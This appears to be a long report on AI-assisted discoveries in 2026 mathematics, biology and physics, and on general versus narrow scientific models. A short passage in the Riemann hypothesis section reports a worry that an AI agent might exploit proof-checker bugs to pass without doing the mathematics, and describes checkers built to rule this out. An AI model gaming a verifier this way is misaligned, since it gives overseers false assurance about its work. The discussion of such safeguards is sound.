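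On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. In a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes the proof as enormous and written only in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On a very early reading, he thought it drew on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

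Besides posing the question, Alpöge chose a starting point in October, an older argument that proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a way of adapting it. Claude then supplied much of the mathematical machinery, some of it from areas where Alpöge was not an expert, and made a crucial suggestion about how many times to repeat one construction.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Checking the statement matters because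 Lean accepts any valid proof, even if it proves a different theorem from the one people wanted.

Several programs written by different people then checked the proof's logic. One accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Earlier in the year, AI had helped people find a series of such bugs, and some worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) reported in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one he built, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof.

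Claude may have brought the proof forward by decades, or by only a few years if the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo can repair a separate proof he was already working on without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by Masullo's own account his 940-page manuscript is far from ready. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050.

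### VP versus VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP and VNP are different. Leslie Valiant posed this problem in 1979. It is an algebraic version of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Valiant's conjecture concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2×2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas have more terms for larger matrices but still differ only in their signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size, *n*.

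Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum that each proof establishes, where *c* is a positive constant:

*Anthropic: exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))*

*OpenAI: exp(c × (log n)^(5/4))*

If *c* is 1, Anthropic's minimum equals *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3). This exponent keeps growing with *n*, so the minimum eventually exceeds *n*^5, *n*^10 and every other fixed power of *n*. The exponent grows very slowly, reaching 10 only when *n* has about 435 digits. The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2^*n* steps, so the number of steps needed may be far higher than either minimum. The results still go well beyond earlier ones. For more than forty years, nobody had proved a minimum for the permanent higher than about *n*² log *n*, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

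An internal research model of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof comes with about 440,000 lines of Lean. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at important points.

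OpenAI published less than four hours after Anthropic, so each model's counterfactual contribution is close to zero, as with Newton and Leibniz on calculus. OpenAI may have hurried its release, in which case the real gap was longer. But general models as a group contributed a lot, given how long people had been stuck.

P versus NP itself remains open. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur of Cambridge says the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, while Varun Kanade of Oxford says P versus NP will still need new methods.

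### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. If the system also includes the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with the class group, which has more elements when factorisation fails in more ways.

In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. For number systems built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted that the class group has, on average, exactly 2 elements that give the identity when five copies are combined. The identity always qualifies, so every group has at least one such element. Most groups have only that one, and a minority have 5, 25 or more.

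Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding result for three in 1971, but nobody had even shown that the average for five had an upper limit (新智元, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证*, 2026).

Google DeepMind posted a 191-page proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture for the prime five on 2 December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. Pagano also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. Cogentic wrote the main theorems in Lean, which verified them without additional axioms. The conjecture makes a similar prediction for every odd prime, and the cases from seven upwards are still open.

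Google had posted six other papers by Cogentic a week earlier. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that no mathematician took part and that the system worked from the problem statements alone. One of the papers gives a fast method for finding near-equilibrium strategies in two-player games and reduces the guaranteed error from just over 1/3 to 1/5.

### Could a narrow prover have done the same?

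Specialised provers are still competitive once somebody has stated a problem in Lean. Axiom Math's theorem prover, Axiom Prover, ranked first on Lean's leaderboard of hard formal problems in September 2026, with 264 solved. Participants submit their own solutions, so the ranking doesn't show how the systems would compare with equal computing budgets.

The November proofs also required a strategy. Finding one for the Riemann hypothesis meant combining ideas from distant parts of mathematics and discussing half-formed ones with a person. A narrow prover might have written much of the Lean code, but it probably could not have found the strategy. This is a judgement, because nobody has published a test comparing a specialised prover with a general model on the same major open problem with the same computing power.

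Matrix multiplication provides the closest thing to such a test. AlphaTensor, a narrow DeepMind system from 2022, only searched for multiplication methods. It found one for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it did no better than Strassen's 49. AlphaEvolve, which uses a general model, beat AlphaTensor for ordinary numbers, though it also benefited from nearly three more years of progress in AI.

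Work on the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless liquid, suggests that narrow and general systems can also complement each other. The problem is to show that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. In September 2026 Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar used a narrow neural network, trained to satisfy the equations, to find a promising candidate. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) notes that they still lacked a rigorous proof that the candidate was stable, and that they had used other AI mainly for secondary tasks such as searching the literature. Two months later Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, produced a readable proof that singularities do form.

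Many specialised provers start from a general language model or learn from the output of a stronger one, so better general models may also lead to better narrow ones.

### What the results are worth outside mathematics

The clearest practical gains come from algorithms. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve had been recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the matrix operations used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. These are Google's own figures, but a company can measure such savings directly.

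Narrow systems have made similar gains. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev found sorting routines that were up to 70% faster for very short lists and about 1.7% faster for long ones, and programmers added them to a standard C++ library.

Claude has also found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic describes one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A second attack applies to versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that have fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, so it doesn't break the encryption people rely on. It is much better to find a flaw in a scheme like HAWK before many people depend on it, but there is no good estimate of how much finding it early is worth.

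Faster factoring would threaten much of today's encryption, and two of Cogentic's papers are about factoring. They improve what mathematicians can prove about factoring time but don't make factoring faster in practice. One gives a method whose proven running time has the same general form as the estimated running time of the best practical method, but with a constant in the exponent more than fifty times as large. By a rough calculation, the proven limit on the time to factor a 2,048-bit number is longer than it would take to try every possible divisor.

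The Riemann proof has a similarly small direct effect. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test of whether a number is prime, but its answers were guaranteed only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, but it makes little difference to encryption software, which already uses a randomised version of the test with a negligible chance of error. Engineers will not need to change how they model liquids either. In another post, written five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) said the Navier–Stokes problem was not important for direct physical applications, because people already understand well what fluid simulations can and cannot do.

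Making formal proofs easier to produce may be more useful than the theorems themselves. The methods that verify a theorem can also show that a program or chip design meets its specification. Companies have usually reserved such work for critical systems because it takes experts so long. If general models reduce the effort as much as they did for the Fermat project, many more programs could have such proofs. No measurements of the savings are available yet.

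Mathematicians value famous problems largely because solving them requires new ideas, though it can take decades to find other uses for those ideas. Tao worried in the same post that an AI-generated solution could spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. By 20 November, the proof about the Euler equations was readable, but Tao thought the new Navier–Stokes paper still needed a proper rewrite. The Riemann proof existed only as code, and Williams reports that it was too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would be useful in other areas.

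## What have general models discovered in the natural sciences?

General models have found an unusual enzyme system in viruses, identified how some DNA spreads between bacteria, and helped physicists with proofs and calculations. In the biological cases, people chose the problems and did the laboratory work. Two of the best-known findings matched results that human teams had not yet published.

### An enzyme system resembling CRISPR

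Many bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, a row of repeated DNA sequences separated by fragments of viral DNA. The cell copies the row into short RNAs that guide an enzyme to cut matching DNA. Researchers can change the guide RNA, so they adapted the system to edit genes. An enzyme gene beside a row of repeats is therefore worth investigating.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The company named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In ART, the gene for this enzyme sits next to a partner gene of unknown function and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

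In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say they used a language model because ordinary search software misses oddities that nobody thought to look for. Such software looks for relatives of known systems and sorts them by features chosen in advance. An expert reading the raw sequences might notice the oddities, but the databases hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years.

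*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search run by agents based on Claude Mythos 5. The team chose the enzyme family and wrote a single research brief telling Claude to look for unknown systems of this kind among 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent people 19 reports.

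An agent found ART during a detour. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, searched earlier research for anything similar and reported the find. Noticing the pattern was the decisive step, so ART counts as a general model's discovery, though it depended on the database. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic credits Claude with noticing the repeats and the partner gene.

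Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they do something useful. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and found it an exciting example of agents contributing to biology, according to *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026).

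Even if Claude saved biologists years of searching, they still have to find out what ART does, and CRISPR's history suggests that much work may remain. Japanese researchers reported CRISPR's odd repeats in 1987. Experiments showed about twenty years later that the repeats were part of an immune system, and regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine in 2023.

### The Copenhagen team's account

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that ART was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his team there. The team had been sharing that work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

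Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Anthropic's announcement mentions "only high-level direction from our scientists". The session transcripts support this for the 21.5-hour search, since Yoon and colleagues could use them to see how Claude came across the repeats. But they can't show what anyone knew or suspected when choosing which enzymes to search for.

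Who is right makes little difference to how much Claude contributed to science. The Copenhagen team already had the finding, so without Claude the world would have learned of it when that team published. If that would have been a year later, Claude deserves credit for one year of whatever benefits ART turns out to have, and possibly less, because the experiments on its function might not have started any sooner.

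The dispute matters much more for predicting what such models will do next. If Claude noticed the repeats unaided, its successors could search every large sequence database in the same way. If some hint of the Copenhagen work reached the search, through a person or through data, ART is weak evidence that Claude can find such systems on its own. Anthropic could help settle this by repeating the search on several other enzyme families and reporting how many of the resulting systems laboratory tests confirm, since one striking success among 19 reports doesn't show how often the search succeeds.

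### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage tails

In 2025, work by Google's AI co-scientist similarly overlapped with unpublished research, but the overlap was deliberate. The system is a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist supplies a research question, and some agents search the literature and write hypotheses while others criticise them. The agents then compare the hypotheses in simulated debates, use the results to give each one a chess-style rating, and try to improve the best ones.

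José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave the system a question they had already answered. They study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The shells have no tails of their own, and a phage needs a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. Each tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same pieces of DNA turn up in very different species. The team's experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from different kinds of phage, which lets the DNA enter different kinds of bacteria.

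The team had not yet published that explanation when it gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem. Two days later, the system returned the same explanation as its top-ranked hypothesis. Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

The co-scientist had received part of the answer in a 2023 paper by the same team, which reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. It still had to work out that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés told New Scientist that all the parts of the answer had been published but nobody had put them together.

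The co-scientist added nothing to this discovery, because the people who asked the question already knew the answer. As a test of ability, however, the exercise shares a strength with the CASP protein-folding contest, since the answer was not yet public. It is better evidence than ART in this respect, because Penadés's team knew exactly what it had given the system. But CASP uses dozens of proteins, and this was one question, written by people who knew which facts were relevant. A scientist who has not yet solved the problem may leave out the important paper or ask about the wrong thing.

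The work took the team about a decade, and Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. He also said that the co-scientist offered four other plausible hypotheses, one of which was new to the team. Any contribution from the system would come from that one, if experiments support it.

Google also reported that, in laboratory tests of treatments the co-scientist suggested, a compound called KIRA6 slowed the growth of leukaemia cells and several drugs reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected to the liver result, telling New Scientist that researchers already knew these drugs worked against scarring. This overlap differs from the one in the phage case because, when the earlier work is in print, a correct suggestion may show only that the model has read it.

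### Robin and an eye-disease candidate

Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse announced in May 2025, went further than the co-scientist by analysing the results of experiments it suggested and using them to plan the next round. It combines several language-model agents, some of which search and summarise papers while another analyses experimental data.

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. In this disease, a layer of cells behind the retina stops clearing away debris properly. Robin proposed looking for a drug that would make these cells engulf more debris, suggested a laboratory test for this and listed drugs to try. People carried out the experiments. One of the drugs, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells engulf more debris. Robin then proposed an experiment to see which genes the drug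 switched on, and its analysis found more activity in a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.

In the second round, Robin suggested ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It worked better than the first drug. The project took about two and a half months from idea to finished paper.

FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. The novelty is modest, because others had already studied ROCK blockers in retinal cells, and a specialist might well have thought of trying ripasudil. The evidence also comes only from cells in a dish. Engulfing more debris may not preserve anyone's sight, and finding out would require the same slow clinical trials that every other drug needs. Robin's more important achievement was probably completing two rounds of hypothesis, experiment and analysis, with people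 needed mainly for the lab work.

### Vault particles

*Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) reports another of Anthropic's results in biology. This result has much firmer laboratory confirmation than ART, although Claude's part in it was less original. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles made mostly of 78 copies of one protein. A typical human cell contains about 10,000 of them. Researchers first isolated them in 1986 but still don't know what they do. Mice that lack one or another vault component survive.

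One way to find out what the human vault protein does is to study its relatives in simpler organisms, which has revealed what several other human proteins do. Biologists had already found relatives of the vault protein in bacteria and phages. The idea that the bacterial ones might form vault-like particles also came from biologists, some years earlier. *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, by Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues, shows that some do.

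Claude sped up almost every stage of the work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic公布Claude生物学研究成果* (2026), it searched about 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the vault protein and helped the scientists design DNA for 44 candidates. The scientists put the DNA into *E. coli* to produce the proteins, and isolated vault particles from eight of the candidates.

Claude also helped speed up the purification, which normally takes about three days. The team used a column packed with porous beads. Small molecules enter the pores and come out slowly, while particles as large as vaults pass straight through the column. Claude suggested loading the contents of the broken cells directly onto the column, and the time from cells to a microscope sample fell to about 90 minutes. At that rate, preparing 44 candidates one after another would take 66 hours instead of 132 days. A laboratory would process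 several at once, so the actual saving was smaller, but the faster method makes it practical to test many more candidates.

Claude's agents then ran RELION, a standard program that combines thousands of blurred electron-microscope images into a three-dimensional structure. With guidance from the scientists, the agents produced a first complete model in 34 hours and final maps in about a week. The best-studied particle, from a phage, has 96 copies of its protein and holds about 25% more than a human vault. Adding extra segments to the protein made the particles even larger, so engineers might one day use them as containers of adjustable size, for example to carry drugs.

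Claude depended on RELION to produce the structure, so that result came from a hybrid system. The purification step was closer to an ordinary suggestion from a good colleague. Neither establishes what vaults do. The project took less than four months, and the same scientists could probably have reached the same result more slowly without Claude, so Claude's credit here is fairly clearly for saving time.

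### Two results in theoretical physics

Physicists have also used general models on problems that need no laboratory. The Standard Model describes all the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by starting from particles that don't interact and adding a series of corrections. This method works extremely well for many purposes, but it breaks down when forces are strong and doesn't completely define the theory.

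An alternative is to replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, so that every quantity is well defined, and then study what happens as the grid gets finer. Physicists have done this for decades with the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Particles can be left-handed or right-handed, depending on the direction of their spin relative to their motion, and the weak force is much harder to put on a lattice because it treats the two kinds differently. On a simple lattice, every left-handed particle acquires an unwanted right-handed twin. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that the obvious ways of avoiding this can't work.

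In November 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Science* page a candidate lattice definition of the whole Standard Model, and credited GPT-6 Astra with helping to turn the idea into a detailed proof. By that account, the model contributed mainly to the proof rather than the original idea. No experiment can confirm the result directly, because a correct lattice version would make the same predictions as the theory physicists already use. Its validity depends on the proof, and in particular on whether the right theory emerges as the lattice gets finer.

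Claude solved another problem by sheer calculation. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field that researchers knew how to solve in principle but that seemed to need too much computation. A month later Claude had done it, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website. The result describes how particles scatter in a simplified theory related to that of the strong force. Each "loop" is a further level of correction, and the difficulty rises steeply with each one. Von Hippel wanted a computational test because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. Because the test was computational, the result is only weak evidence of whether Claude can come up with new physics.

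### Can scientists tell which ideas will work?

Companies chose to publicise these successes, so they don't show how good a typical AI-generated idea is. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had experts rate a large number of ideas, in a study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, a branch of computer science. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from people, rated those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those written by experts.

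In a 2025 follow-up, the Stanford team tested these ratings by having 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the AI's earlier advantage disappeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, so its successors may do better, but it is probably not the only model whose ideas look better than they turn out.

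In a far larger exercise in 2026, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas in their own fields. Specialists are well placed to judge whether an idea is new and worth trying, but their ratings are predictions, which are weaker evidence than laboratory confirmation.

### Why experiments slow these systems down

AI has benefited in mathematics from results that are easy to check, but testing a proposed mechanism in a cell requires an experiment. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

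Slow tests limit how often an agent can learn from its mistakes. An agent can go through about half a million rounds of improvement in a year if it is working on a program that takes a minute to score, but only 26 if each round requires two weeks of growing and measuring cells. A laboratory can run many tests at once, but that doesn't help when the choice of the next experiment depends on the last result. For example, Claude can design proteins in a day or two, but testing them still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

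Experiments are also noisy, so they can support false hypotheses, whereas Lean's kernel accepts no false proofs. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 hypotheses are true, and that experiments support 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. They will support 40 true hypotheses and about 48 false ones, so most of the apparent discoveries will be wrong. Repeating the experiments on those 88 would leave about 32 true hypotheses and only 2 or 3 false ones, but it would take another round and lose 8 real discoveries. At $1,000 a test, the first round would cost $1 million.

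The same problem affects training. In this example, a developer who rewarded a model for every supported hypothesis would reward wrong hypotheses more often than right ones. Anthropic makes the related point that biology offers few of the simple, checkable rewards that help models learn to write software.

Agents can make mistakes even when the data they need already exist. Anthropic describes a test in which agents had to collect genetic sequences from a standard database of viruses, and even the strongest models were not reliably accurate enough. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the agents used a conventional program that retrieves the data by fixed rules. This weakness is comparatively easy to fix because programmers can build such a tool once for every agent to use.

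Better models could also ease the shortage of experimental results by choosing more informative experiments or, as with the vaults, by making experiments faster. Biology experiments will still take time because cells have to grow. People are likely to remain heavily involved for some time. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over much of the exploration and execution while scientists continue to frame the problems and judge the results.

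## Are general models replacing narrow ones?

General models are mostly not replacing narrow ones yet. Scientists use the two for different jobs, and general models that design proteins still rely on narrow tools for much of the work. But Claude Fable 5.2 now predicts protein sequences better than leading open protein language models, apparently because Anthropic trained it on the same kind of data.

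### What scientists use each kind for

The broadest evidence comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*. They picked out the scientific work from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and compared it, by research task, with publication records for more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Scientists used Gemini mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, while they used specialised models for predictions, data and classifications within a particular field. The two sets of tasks overlapped little.

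Codreanu and colleagues call narrow and general systems complements. Their data suggest that the two aren't yet close substitutes, but tools that do different jobs aren't necessarily complements. A laboratory may need both a microscope and a word processor, but a better word processor doesn't make the microscope more useful. Showing that the systems are complements would require comparing scientists who have both kinds with scientists who have only one. Google funded the study and develops both kinds, so it benefits if people think they need both.

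The surveyed scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards experiments and checking, where a chatbot helps less.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, about 250 of whom also answered a survey. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. About two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop ideas, but only about 23% of the messages on ideas asked it to propose a research question, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

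Those surveyed thought they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. That would cut the time for a task by 47%, which matches Google's figure of seven hours saved if scientists use AI on work that would otherwise take about 15 hours a week. But both figures are people's own estimates, and OpenAI's came from scientists who had signed up for a free ChatGPT plan. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), says that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. About 45% of respondents also said they had to spend time checking or correcting the answers.

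The survey's most quoted result, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, is weaker still, because it measures only what scientists expect and nobody has measured such an acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, and about half thought AI would bring it forward by three to six years.

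Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers another 207,000 research sessions, and like the Gemini and ChatGPT records, these come from the product's own developer. A chatbot's records also can't show whether a scientist stopped using a narrow tool because the chatbot became good enough. To find that out, we need a field where people have tested both kinds of system on the same task, and the best example is protein science.

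### Claude's binder campaign

In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design proteins to bind to 15 targets. Laboratory tests confirmed binders for 14 of them, with hit rates of about 22–35%.

Claude did this by running specialised tools, as Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. Programs such as RFdiffusion3 generate a shape that should fit against the target. ProteinMPNN then chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Structure predictors such as Protenix check whether the sequence is likely to fold and bind as intended, so Claude can discard poor designs before anyone pays to make them. The campaign took 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, the same as running one chip for 17 months. Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000.

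People also supplied much of the expertise. Anthropic's prompt was about 30,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short book, and covered which tools to use, which scores to trust and how designs tend to fail. Horsman thinks only a couple of thousand people could have written it.

Claude was operating narrow systems here. Horsman says a good laboratory could have achieved the same result a couple of years earlier, so Claude's contribution was mainly to save experts' time and let less experienced people run such a campaign. That could still be valuable, because there are far more biologists than experts in protein design. Without the specialised tools, the campaign would probably not have produced most of its binders, whereas an expert could have replaced Claude.

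### GPT-6's designs

OpenAI gave its general model more of the design work. GPT-6.2 created the shapes by reasoning and writing code, but specialised models still supplied the sequences and screened the designs, so this was a hybrid system by the definition used here. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (11%) showed binding.

The hit rate was lower than Claude's 22–35% with specialised tools, and much lower than the 36–88% that Biohub reported for compact designs made with ESMFold2, a narrow system. One would expect this if narrow tools still produce better shapes. But the three organisations chose different targets and ran their own tests, so the comparison is weak evidence.

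It is also hard to tell how much of the 11% is due to GPT-6.2. Good sequence design and strict screening might yield a few binders even from crude shapes. The best control would be to put shapes from a simple program through the same later steps and compare the hit rates.

OpenAI also had its models write new sequences for three-dimensional protein structures, a step for which Claude's campaign used ProteinMPNN. If general models become good at every step, they will no longer need to call the narrow tools.

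### Tu's test on little-studied proteins

The strongest evidence that a general model can match a narrow one comes from *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026). Tu investigated whether general models had learned from databases of protein sequences or only from what people write about proteins. Famous proteins can't be used to test this, because their sequences appear in so many papers that a model may have memorized them from there.

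Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. They came from 167 families of unknown function. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and no protein had a close relative in UniProt, a large sequence database.

Tu cut each protein sequence at five points, gave the model everything before each cut, and asked it for the next ten amino acids. Tu scored only the first of the ten. The model then repeated the task on a copy of each protein with its amino acids shuffled. A model that relied only on how common each amino acid is should do equally well on both, so the difference measures what the model has learned about real sequences. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones.

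| Model | Class | Real minus shuffled, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Domain foundation model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Domain foundation model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 14.9 |
| ESM-2 650M | Domain foundation model | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

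The test is unfair to ESM-2, which learned to fill gaps using the amino acids on both sides. When Tu let it see both sides, it reached 34.6 points, still well below Fable 5.2. Companies may have stronger unreleased protein models, so Tu's result doesn't show that Claude beats every narrow system, even at this task.

Several clues suggest that Claude's skill comes from protein data rather than from general intelligence. Like a protein language model, Claude did better on families with more known members, as one would expect if it had learned from the sequences themselves. Its score also jumped from 0.9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 to 8.9 with its successor, Opus 4.7. Other developers' models stayed near zero, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about as capable as Fable 5.2 in general.

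Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen later tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no earlier relative with a sequence at least 50% identical. The latest Claude models could still predict these proteins, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. They seem to have learned patterns that carry over to new proteins, as a protein language model does.

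General models can therefore gain a narrow skill by training on narrow data. If they usually gain such skills this way, they will replace narrow systems one field at a time, as developers decide to add each field's data, and a model that is only larger or better at reasoning won't necessarily catch up. Tu's result also shows a limit of the Google usage study. Gemini has shown no sign of having learned protein sequences at scale, so records of its use were unlikely to show scientists replacing their protein models with a chatbot.

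Predicting the next amino acid is only a training exercise, however. Biologists want to know a protein's structure, what it does and how a mutation would change it.

### Ranking mutations

One practical task for a model is to rank *variants*, copies of a protein with some amino acids changed, by how well each should work. Researchers compare its ranking with one based on laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

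General models without Claude's apparent training can do this too. Tu notes that Atharv Jayprakash found GPT-6 Astra as good as ESM-2 at ranking variants of SOD1, a well-studied human protein, and that the same result held across many proteins in a benchmark called PG-LLM. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored only 2.9 points on Tu's test. It may be relying on the scientific literature and on general chemistry, such as the fact that putting a charged amino acid in a protein's water-repelling core usually does damage. Training on huge numbers of sequences may therefore not be the only way to gain a narrow skill.

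Matching ESM-2 is an achievement, but narrow models are still improving. On ProteinGym, the standard test, ESM-2 has a correlation of 0.414 for substitutions, the highest among models that read a single sequence. In *Permuted Evolutionary Tuning Improves Protein Language Modeling for Variant Effect Prediction*, Shoer, Adams and colleagues (2026) raised an older protein model's correlation from 0.397 to 0.432 with a new training exercise. On insertions and deletions, which are harder for such models to represent, its correlation more than doubled, from 0.215 to 0.491.

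### Can a general model fold a protein by itself?

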